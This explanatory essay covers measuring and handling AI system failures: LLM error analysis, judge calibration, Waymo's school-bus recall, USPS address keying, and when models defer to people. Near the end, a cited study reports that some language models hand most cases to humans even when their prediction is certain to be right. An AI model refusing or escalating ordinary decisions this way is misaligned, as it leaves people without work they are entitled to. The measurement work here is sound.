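Atla's *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* reports measurements of two ways to group errors, though Atla sells tools for this work. When a language model grouped the errors directly, 54.7% of the resulting patterns were specific enough to be useful, compared with 87.5% when software first grouped errors with similar wording and a model then described each group. But another model judged which patterns were specific, and in a small test it identified only 71% of the patterns that people had labeled specific.

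More recent tools do better. In *Claude's new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026) reports trying an Anthropic tool on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant in September 2026. It found problems with handoffs, formatting and voice calls, including some that earlier automatic approaches had missed. He called it the strongest performance he had seen from a tool working in one pass.

He was less happy with the tool's next steps. It required him to choose a failure to test before he had read any conversations. It then built a single check that combined four different mistakes in transferring calls, so a fail didn't show which one had occurred. Later it prompted him to say whether he would have scored any case differently, without showing him enough to answer. The tool was good at finding candidate problems, but he still had to work out which were real and worth fixing.

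The model can also help while the person reads. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes Error Discovery, a free set of instructions for a coding agent from Husain and Shankar's course. The agent studies the data, builds a web page for reading traces and picks a varied first batch. The person annotates at least 30 traces without suggestions, because early suggestions can bias their judgment.

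After that, the agent updates the list of failure modes as the person writes notes, and searches earlier traces for each new pattern. It also chooses the next trace to read, either a likely repeat of a known failure or something different. Choosing the examples most useful for a person to label is called active learning. The person accepts or rejects each suggestion.

This probably saves a lot of reading, although Husain gives no figures for how much. But if the agent picks traces because they look like handoff failures, the share of handoff failures in the batch is a poor guide to how often they happen. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, advise keeping some random traces in every batch so that the reader can find problems the agent isn't looking for. The random traces are also the ones to use for estimating frequencies.

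### Automated judges and their errors

Once a team knows its assistant's failure modes, it will want to track them over thousands of conversations. Ordinary code can check whether a text message contains web formatting. Deciding whether the assistant should have handed a customer to a human takes judgment, so teams often use a second language model as a judge. Husain's handoff judge has a list of seven kinds of failure, such as ignoring a request for a human or mishandling a billing dispute, and answers true or false for each conversation.

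The team has to test the judge against the expert's labels before relying on it. Husain and Shankar recommend labelling 100 to 200 examples for each failure mode. The team can put 10% to 20% of these in the judge's instructions as examples, use 40% to 45% to refine those instructions, and keep the rest for a final test.

Scoring the judge by how often it agrees with the expert can be very misleading. If a failure happens in 10% of conversations, a judge that passes everything agrees with the expert 90% of the time and never catches a failure. Husain and Shankar instead use two measures. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad outputs that it fails.

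With these two rates, the team can correct the judge's overall result. Let the true pass rate be t. The judge passes a share TPR of the good outputs and wrongly passes a share 1 − TNR of the bad ones, so the pass rate it reports is:

observed = t × TPR + (1 − t) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for t gives:

t = (observed + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 92% of outputs, with a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 80%. The true pass rate is then 0.72 / 0.75, or 96%. In 1,000 outputs, the numbers look like this:

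| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 912 | 48 | 960 |
| Bad outputs | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The judge reported an error rate of 8% when the real one was 4%, and 48 of the 80 outputs it marked as failures were fine. The correction fixes the total but doesn't identify those 48, so someone still has to read the failures. For a judge that passes everything, the formula divides zero by zero, which makes sense because such a judge provides no information.

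The corrected figure depends on both rates and, at high accuracy, especially on the TPR. If the TPR were 92% instead of 95%, the true pass rate would be 100%. If it were 98%, the true pass rate would be about 92%. Husain and Shankar suggest using 30 to 50 good examples in the final test when possible, but if a team measures a TPR of 95% on 50 examples, the true TPR could be anywhere from about 85% to 98%. The team therefore couldn't tell whether its product fails 8% of the time or almost never. A judge tested on so few examples is useful for spotting large changes, but a team trying to show that it has reached 99% needs many more labels.

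The formula also assumes the judge is as accurate on new conversations as it was on the labelled ones. This can stop being true when different customers arrive or the assistant starts failing in new ways, so the team has to keep checking the judge against fresh labels.

### What 100 conversations miss

A random sample of 100 conversations has a 63% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 100 conversations (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). For a failure that occurs once in 1,000, the chance is under 10%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer failure, someone would have to read about 3,000 conversations, which takes 25 hours at 30 seconds each.

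Even if the reader goes through another 100 random conversations and finds no new failure modes, the undiscovered modes together could still affect up to 3% of conversations, by the rule of three. Reading until nothing new turns up is a good way to find the common problems, but a team that wants 99% or 99.9% accuracy needs other ways to find the rare ones.

Finding failures through complaints takes the least work because customers report the problems themselves. Complaints can also come from any conversation, not just those in a sample. But many people don't complain, and some don't know anything went wrong. The customer with two in-person bookings, for example, went on to ask how to get an apartment. Husain and Shankar list complaints among their methods but don't measure what share of failures complaints reveal.

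Targeted sampling means looking for signs that often accompany a failure, such as retries, unusually long conversations or a particular sequence of tool calls. For double bookings, a team could pull every conversation in which the scheduling tool ran twice. Suppose double bookings occur in one of every 1,000 conversations, and the tool runs twice in 2% of conversations, including every one with a double booking. One in 20 of the selected conversations would contain a double booking, and a team that read 100 of them would almost certainly find one. The case for this method is mostly arithmetic like this, and it depends on the team guessing the right sign.

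Synthetic cases can cover situations that no customer has raised yet. According to *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, a talk by Husain, a team that just asks a language model for 50 test questions gets generic ones. For Rechat, a company with an assistant for real-estate agents, he instead combined features (such as property search), scenarios (such as no matching homes) and types of customer (such as a first-time buyer). Four of each give 64 combinations, and a model can write a realistic request for each one.

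The team then has to check that each request creates the intended situation. For example, a search meant to find nothing should return nothing from the test database. Husain says these cases helped Rechat fix problems before users ran into them, but he doesn't say how many. Synthetic cases can't show how often a failure happens in real use.

Production monitors run the automated checks on live traffic. Shankar samples her own product's traces every week or so and runs her judges on them, and every few weeks she notices something new, such as an unfamiliar type of contract. This is one practitioner's experience, but the judge from the worked example gives an estimate of the time monitoring could save. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 conversations, the judge would flag about 508 of 10,000 conversations, including 8 of the 10 real failures. Reading the flagged conversations would take about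 four hours, compared with 83 hours for all 10,000. However, each judge checks only for a failure the team already knows about.

### Starting from the design

Engineers who build aircraft or rockets can't wait for failures and then count them, so they use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from the design. A team goes through each part or step of the system and asks how it could fail and what would happen next. The US military published a procedure for FMEA in 1949, NASA used it in the Apollo programme, and carmakers adopted it in the 1970s.

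In the common version, the team scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 on three scales: severity, occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detection (how hard it is to catch in time). Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the team starts with the failures with the highest numbers.

FMEA can find serious problems before they happen, and it could have found some of Nurture Boss's before the first customer arrived. The assistant had a tool to book a tour but no way to move one, and anyone going through the design step by step would probably have asked what happens when a customer wants to reschedule. They would have been less likely to predict the conversation about the bathroom. Reading conversations finds problems like that, which nobody would think of.

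Critics have long objected to multiplying the scores, because the scores are rankings and a severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 4. In one widely used car-industry table, halving the occurrence score from 10 to 5 corresponds to a 200-fold drop in the failure rate, from one in 10 to one in 2,000.

Multiplying the scores can produce absurd rankings. Suppose a team gives double bookings 4 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 7 for detection, and gives a leak of tenants' private records 10, 2 and 8. The products are 168 and 160, so the double bookings rank above the leak.

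Defenders reply that the number is only meant to help organise the discussion, that most of the benefit comes from going through the design together, and that a sensible team deals with severe failures whatever their score. That's partly fair, but it justifies the discussion more than it justifies multiplying the scores. In 2019 the American and German car-industry associations dropped the product from their joint handbook and replaced it with a table that gives severity the most weight. A team with real data can avoid the problem by using estimated frequencies and costs instead of the scores.

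### Borrowing a list of failures

A team can also start from an existing list of failure modes. One of the best known for AI agents is MAST, which a group led from UC Berkeley published in 2025. Experts studied 150 traces from systems in which several AI agents share a task, and they built the categories from what they saw, much as Husain did with the leasing conversations. They identified 14 failure modes in three groups: flaws in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results.

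To test the definitions, several experts independently labelled the same traces. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The group then used a language model to label more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent systems.

Teams can now apply the list with little work. Potato's *Agent Failure-Mode Taxonomy (MAST)* describes an annotation tool that loads all 14 modes with their definitions and can have a model suggest labels for people to check. A shared list makes it easier to compare systems, and it may help a reader notice failures they would have missed.

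It's less useful for deciding what to fix. One mode, "Disobey task specification", could cover both ignoring the request about the bathroom and offering a virtual tour that doesn't exist. The first might need a better apartment search and the second a line in the assistant's instructions, so Nurture Boss would still have to read the conversations.

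## Waymo and stopped school buses: incidents before and after a software fix

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In autumn 2025, some of its cars illegally drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo found a cause and updated every car within weeks, but more incidents followed.

The incident that drew attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, when a Waymo car came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus whose red lights were flashing. The car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm (a folding stop sign). *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives this account. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, opened an investigation with this notice on 17 October.

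### Two sensible rules in conflict

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault behind such incidents. Its cars were programmed to stop for school buses with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. In August, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software could calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and move the car forward to clear the way while the lights were still flashing.

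| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo issues the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet gets the release |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on |
| October | Engineers look into a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides on a hotfix, outside the normal release schedule |
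| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix on all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

The recall covered 3,067 cars, but none had to go to a garage, because Waymo owns them all and had already updated their software. The company knew of 12 citations connected with the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

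This was a regression in a mature system, which had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. According to Waymo, the rule against blocking buses already existed and hadn't caused this behaviour before. The predictions that the rule relied on had changed. A team could test a new prediction method in isolation, find it more accurate than the old one, and still release a car that drives past stopped school buses. Testing the whole car would be more likely to catch the problem. The team could put the car near a stopped bus, in a simulator or on a closed road, leave the bus's lights flashing for a minute, and check that the car doesn't move.

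Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, asked in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* how such a fault could have passed Waymo's validation. Waymo didn't address this in the recall report. Waymo's monitoring after release worked better, since the company decided on a hotfix about six weeks after wide deployment. But all the cars run the same software, so the whole fleet had the fault during those weeks, whereas a human driver who ignores school buses is a danger only on that driver's own routes. Shared software also lets a fix spread quickly, in this case within 12 days.

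### What the cameras in Austin recorded

Most of the publicly documented incidents come from Austin, Texas, where school buses carry cameras that film cars passing an extended stop arm. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district's bus drivers hadn't reported any violations, and the district found them when it reviewed its video after the Atlanta incident. In Atlanta, as Koopman notes, reports depend on someone catching a violation as it happens. A city without cameras could therefore have the same problem and know of few incidents.

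By 20 November the Austin school district had counted 19 incidents since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. It listed them in a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). In one, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place.

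Those five incidents are weaker evidence against the fix than they seem, because some or all of the cars may not have had it yet. Waymo was still installing it until 17 November, and the district's 19 videos end on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. If any of the five cars lacked the fix, Waymo gave its assurance too early.

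Cars still waiting for the hotfix can't explain the later incidents. On 1 December, two weeks after the last car got it, a Waymo passed a school bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses*. By mid-January the school district had counted 24 incidents, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

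In its November letter, the district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. Waymo refused, and the district's police chief said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment", according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). When Waymo announced the recall, it said its recent updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

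There is a reasonable case for refusing. On its safety page, Waymo reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin, compared with 3.25 for human drivers. At those rates, having people drive the same miles would add nearly three injury crashes per million miles. A reader commenting on Koopman's article asked whether cars that are much safer overall might be worth having even if they do worse in a few rare situations.

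But Waymo had options besides running its full service or suspending it. Koopman suggests that it could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid school buses. As far as he knew, it did neither. Either measure would have cost money but kept most of the safety benefit while Waymo found out whether its fix worked.

### Most of the incidents came after the fix

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the software fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

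A recall query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March.

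Most incidents came after the fix, but that alone doesn't show whether the fix helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before every car had the hotfix. If the later incidents came from the next 18 school weeks, a fix that halved the weekly rate would leave equal numbers before and after. A growing fleet and closer scrutiny would raise the later number further. In Austin, the pace slowed from 19 incidents in the first three months of the school year to five in the next two, which included the winter holidays. The hotfix may well have removed the fault Waymo found, but cars continued passing stopped school buses.

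Waymo's reply is compatible with NHTSA's statement if most of the later incidents happened before the end of March. If true, it would also be good evidence of improvement. Austin's early rate would have produced about 30 incidents in the roughly 20 school weeks between March and early November. By the rule of three, 20 weeks without any would put the rate below about one every seven weeks. However, this is the company's own claim, and an incident doesn't always lead to a citation, as with the first known one on 22 September.

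### One symptom, several causes

A Waymo car can pass a stopped school bus for several reasons, and each needs its own fix. Waymo's recall addressed one. Another emerged on 12 January 2026, when a car stopped for a bus but then passed it after a remote worker wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

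Some incidents may have had causes other than the fault Waymo recalled. Austin's school district alone counted 19 incidents by mid-November, but Waymo connected only 12 citations with that fault, so at least seven of Austin's incidents either drew no citation or had another cause. The district's count starts on 19 August, the day before Waymo issued the faulty release. Most cars didn't have the release during the first few weeks of school, so it probably didn't cause any incidents from that period.

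Suppose the fault caused 60% of the incidents and four other causes accounted for 10% each. A perfect fix would then leave 40% of the incidents, so the school district could rightly say that the cars were still passing its stopped buses even after Waymo's engineers had fixed the fault.

Finding out requires sorting the incidents by cause. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for the material to do this: each incident's video, software version and causes, and any part that remote workers played. Sorting incidents this way is much like Husain's error analysis, but with video instead of conversations.

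The hotfix release also contained other changes to how the cars behave around school buses, so comparing incidents before and after it can't show what effect each change had. Waymo could get a clearer answer by replaying the recorded incidents in a simulator with one change switched on at a time.

Koopman suggests that systems trained end to end on driving data may struggle with rare situations that have their own rules. For example, a stop sign on the side of a bus means something different from one on a post. He raises this as something for other companies to check and doesn't claim that it explains Waymo's incidents.

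### Far fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. On its safety page, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three instead of 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

The school-bus incidents don't appear in these figures because none involved a collision. An average can be excellent despite a failure that most people would find intolerable. Even if one of the cars had seriously injured a child, the count would have risen only from three to four, and the reduction would have fallen from 95% to 93%.

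In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, published an independent comparison called *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It started with 977 incidents that self-driving companies had reported to NHTSA between mid-2021 and the end of 2024. The companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, whereas people often don't report real crashes. So the researchers read the descriptions and kept the incidents they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, in about 50 million miles.

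| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Austin is the exception, but that result is based on two crashes in just over half a million miles. Waymo's true rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times that rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there. The IIHS data end eight months before the August 2025 release, so they don't cover the school-bus fault.

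One criticism is that human drivers are a poor standard. Their crash rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than that still isn't good enough. Teoh and colleagues also caution that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a car "safe", though they consider the average driver a legitimate comparison. Both points are hard to dispute, but for someone choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi, how Waymo compares with the average driver matters more than how it compares with an ideal one.

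Another criticism is that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. This probably explains only part of the difference, because crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle were also down by 82% in Waymo's figures, and Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

The IIHS study also isn't fully independent, because the mileage comes from Waymo. No other robotaxi company publishes enough mileage for a similar comparison.

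### How many miles would be enough?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate) to show with 95% confidence that they do at least as well. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Other goals take longer:

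| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

Waymo's 271 million miles are more than enough to answer the question for injuries, where the difference is also far larger than 20%. They nearly equal RAND's minimum for deaths, but that minimum applies only if there are no deaths. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, and says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result for them.

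The answer also depends on the benchmark. RAND used a national average that includes freeways. In the IIHS data, which exclude them, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Against that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. (The IIHS figure counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes, while RAND's counts deaths, so they aren't directly comparable.)

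Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software, which is a more basic problem. Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly pool versions and that recent miles make up most of the total. Pooling is fair for judging Waymo's past record, but it doesn't guarantee that the next release will be as safe. As Koopman points out, if the school-bus behaviour was new, the earlier miles did not predict it. The August release was out for 11 weeks before the hotfix began. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported for the fleet, Waymo's cars could have driven at most 22 million miles on that release, less than a tenth of RAND's minimum.

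Driving more miles also adds little evidence about how often the cars pass stopped school buses, since only a tiny share of those miles involve one. Estimating that rate requires the number of stopped buses the cars have encountered, which NHTSA asked Waymo to provide for each car. If the cars encountered 3,000 stopped buses and waited correctly every time, Waymo could say with 95% confidence that they pass fewer than one in 1,000.

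## Reading handwritten addresses: sending the hard ones to people

Waymo tried to remove a fault from its software. The US Postal Service (USPS) improved its software too, but it also paid people to read the addresses its sorting machines couldn't. This works as long as the machines can detect which addresses they have failed to read.

### From 55 keying centres to one

A sorting machine reads the address on an envelope, looks it up in a database and prints a barcode, which other machines use to sort the letter. Letters without a barcode need sorting by hand. That cost more than $55 per 1,000 letters in the early 2000s, compared with about $5 by machine, according to WhatTheyThink's *Improved Recognition Technology To Save USPS $92.5 Million Annually*.

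In 1991 USPS began sending images of unread envelopes over telephone lines to what became its remote encoding centres. A worker there, called a keyer, types enough of the address for a barcode, while the letter stays at the sorting plant. In 1995 USPS added a slower computer reader that tries to read the images before they go to keyers. According to Mailing Systems Technology's *Becoming More Clear*, the sorter sprayed each unread letter with a fluorescent code, and about 30 minutes later a second pass through the machine matched the code to the address.

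Keying was fast and cheap. GAO's *Postal Service* (1995), an audit for Congress, found that keyers processed about 750 images an hour. Every 1,000 images cost $28.18 with postal employees and $26.61 with contractors, or just under 3 cents an image.

The readers then improved greatly. The figures for 1996 and 2004 come from Srihari and Setlur's *Pattern Recognition at the US Postal Service*, those for 1997 and 2015 from The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016), and the latest from USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024).

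| Year | Share read by machine | Images keyed by people per year | Centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 35% | 24 billion | |
| 1997 | | 19 billion | 55 |
| 2004 | 90% | 6 billion | 15 |
| 2015 | 99% of letters, 80% of packages | 2 billion | 1 |
| 2024 | About 99% | 0.8 billion | 1 |

The rows don't all count the same mail, so the overall trend is more reliable than the change between any two rows. The reading of handwritten addresses improved most. Tech Monitor reports that the slower reader went from reading 2% of them in 1995 to 86%. Keying fell partly because the software improved and partly because people wrote fewer letters.

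USPS once expected to phase out the keyers. The Salt Lake City centre opened in 1994 and was expected to last ten years. In 2024 it still had more than 730 employees and received 2.3 million images a day, because even a very small share of unread addresses amounts to a lot of mail.

These percentages are the share of addresses the machines read, whether correctly or not, so a machine can raise its read rate by guessing more often. Perhaps for this reason, the 1999 upgrade contract described in *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (Mayer, 1999) rewarded Lockheed Martin both for reading more handwritten mail and for making fewer errors.

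### When to hand a case over

For each image, a postal operator can accept the machine's reading or pay a person to look. The standard rule, which Chow published in 1970, compares the expected costs of the two options.

Let p be the chance that the machine's reading is wrong, and e the cost of an error. Accepting the reading then costs p × e on average. Handing it over costs h for the person's time, plus q × e, where q is the chance that the person gets it wrong. The machine should hand the case over when:

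p × e > h + q × e

Dividing by e gives:

p > h/e + q

Suppose keying an address costs 5 cents, a misrouted letter costs $2 and keyers get 1% of addresses wrong. Keying then costs 7 cents on average, including the keyers' errors, so a person should key the address when the machine's chance of error is above 0.05/2 + 0.01, or 3.5%. At a 10% chance of error, accepting the machine's reading costs 20 cents on average, so a person should key the address. At 2%, accepting it costs 4 cents, so the machine's reading should stand.

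Chow's original rule has no q. As *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains, it is the special case in which the expert is always right. Leaving out human error matters more as errors get more expensive:

| Cost of an error | Threshold with perfect keyers | Threshold with 1% human error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 10% | 11% |
| $2 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| $20 | 0.25% | 1.25% |
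| $2,000 | 0.0025% | 1.0025% |

Replacing the machine's reading with a person's doesn't help if the person is more likely to be wrong, however serious the error would be. A team that assumes its reviewers are perfect would send them many addresses that they read no better than the machine, or worse.

The team therefore has to measure its people's errors as well as its machine's. At the time of the GAO audit, USPS measured keying errors at its contractors' sites but not at its own, and was still negotiating with the unions over how to monitor its own keyers.

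The rule also depends on a real probability of error, so calibration matters as well as discrimination. The probability doesn't have to be exact, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only has to determine which side of the threshold a case is on. If the threshold is 80% confidence, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

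*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example of calibration changing the decision. A model answered a legal question about domestic violence with 90% confidence, but the answer was wrong. Calibration lowered the confidence to 69.6%, just under the threshold of 70.2%, so the system deferred.

### How many cases the machine should keep

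The share of cases the machine keeps is called its coverage. Lower coverage usually means fewer errors among the cases it keeps, but more work for people. Suppose a reader sorts 1,000 letters into four groups: 700 with a 0.2% chance of error, 200 with 2%, 70 with 10% and 30 with 50%. With the same costs as before, handing over the hardest groups first gives:

| Letters handed over | Coverage | Error rate on letters kept | Total errors, including keyers' | Cost of keying and errors |
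|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.7% | 27.4 | $54.80 |
| 30 | 97% | 1.3% | 12.7 | $26.90 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.6% | 6.4 | $17.80 |
| 300 | 70% | 0.2% | 4.4 | $23.80 |
| 1,000 | 0% | | 10.0 | $70.00 |

The cheapest choice is to hand over 100 letters, as the 3.5% threshold implies. The error rate on the letters kept is then only 0.6%, because the threshold applies to the borderline letter and most of the others are much easier. A team that aimed for a 3.5% error rate across all the letters it kept would hand over none, because the machine's overall error rate is already 2.7%. The team would then pay three times as much.

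Handing over everything costs the most and still leaves more errors than handing over 100. Handing over 300 leaves the fewest errors, but preventing each of the two extra errors costs $5 and saves only $2.

The machine got most of the cases sent to people right. In the example, it had read 78 of the 100 letters correctly. *RadAnnotate* (2026) gives real figures for a language model that labels findings in radiology reports. For one type of finding, cutting coverage from 98.8% to 64.6% raised the share of correct labels from 92.7% to 97.8%. If both figures count the same items, about five in six of the labels handed over were already correct.

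### Cases where the person is no better

The calculation so far assumes that keyers have the same error rate on every letter, but the letters that are hard for a machine may also be hard for people. If the machine has a 40% chance of being wrong and a keyer has a 38% chance, and an error costs $2, sending the letter to the keyer saves an average of only 4 cents in errors. That is less than the 5 cents that keying costs, even though 40% is far above the 3.5% threshold.

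Srihari and Setlur describe a letter addressed to John Doe at 123 Main St that could belong at 123 Main St North or 123 Main St South. A keyer can read the envelope perfectly and still not know which. USPS planned to test a commercial database that lists residents by name, which could settle the question without a keyer.

Learning-to-defer methods take this into account. Madras and colleagues introduced the approach in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag developed it further in 2020. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), these methods usually model the human expert's performance explicitly. The system learns from past cases where both the machine's and the person's answers are known, then hands over new cases when the person is likely to do better by enough to justify asking them. Many versions train the machine and the deferral rule together, so the machine can concentrate on cases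 that people find hard.

The data is hard to get because the team needs human answers on a wide range of cases, including easy ones that it would normally never pay a person to look at. The records also go out of date as staff change. Chow's rule with an average human error rate is cruder but requires much less data.

### Language models that decide when to ask

A postal reader applies a threshold that engineers have set, but teams often let a language model decide when to refer a case to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how well eight models do this on real decisions, such as whether a hotel guest had cancelled or a lender had approved a loan.

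Each case came with a hint about how predictable it was, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. The model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or hand the case to a person. Most conditions had 250 cases. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would hand over half its cases.

That level ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to 91% for GPT-5-nano. It was above 100% for two other models, which means they would hand over most cases even when the prediction was certain to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted how cautious a model would be. When the models weren't given the hint, their behaviour implied that they overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

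The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as a handover. If human error is ignored, a model following Chow's rule should then hand over whenever its accuracy is below 75%. GPT-5-mini had made the right choice 65% of the time. This rose to 76% when it was told how bad a wrong answer is, and to 87% when it also reasoned for longer. A small Qwen model improved noticeably only with both changes, from 62% to 79%.

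Training the Qwen model on worked examples raised its score to almost 100%, even on a type of decision it hadn't trained on. But the model had only learned to copy the accuracy from the hint and do some arithmetic, which a line of ordinary code could do. When the researchers removed the hint, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score at the four-to-one cost ratio fell to between 48% and 68%. The training didn't help the model estimate the chance of error, which is the hard part.

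So it makes more sense to set the threshold outside the model, using cases with known answers. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with three levels, much like the post office. A fast model handles the cases with the lowest uncertainty scores, a slower reasoning model takes the next group, and people get the rest. The method tries many pairs of thresholds on a sample and picks the cheapest pair that keeps the error rate under a chosen limit, with a margin for sampling error.

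On a set of competition mathematics problems, this cost 78.5% less than having people answer everything, with an error rate below 5%. The study counts every human answer as correct, so any human errors would add to that rate. The guarantee also holds only while new cases resemble the sample.

A confidence threshold that works for one model can be useless for another. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) found that GPT-4o's confidence never exceeded 0.9 when labelling teaching transcripts, so a threshold of 0.9 would have sent every label to a person. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) applied the same threshold on 15 text-labelling tasks to newer models, including Jev, which picks from a list of answers and gives a probability for each.

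| Model, median task | Share of cases at 0.9 confidence or above | Accuracy on those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26% | 86% |
| Jev | 38% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76% | 74% |

With Fable 5.1, people would have to label four-fifths of the cases. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they would have to label only a quarter, but about one in four of the model's labels for the rest would be wrong.

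### Errors that never reach a person

If the machine reading an address mistakes a 1 for a 7 and the result isn't a real address, the database lookup should catch it. If the result is a real address, the letter gets a valid barcode and no keyer sees it. Better keyers wouldn't help, because they only get the images the machine rejects.

This can affect a large share of the errors. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) studied classifiers that detect hate speech on TikTok. When the classifiers were trained on a language model's labels, 11% to 39% of their errors had a confidence above 0.9.

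Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, 30 of them with high confidence. It sends the other 70 errors to people, along with 130 cases it got right, and people get 1% of these 200 wrong. That leaves 32 errors, so the error rate falls from 10% to 3.2%, a gain of about half a nine. Even if people made no mistakes, the rate would still be 3%. The team can get below that only by making the machine more accurate, improving its confidence scores or sending people many more cases.

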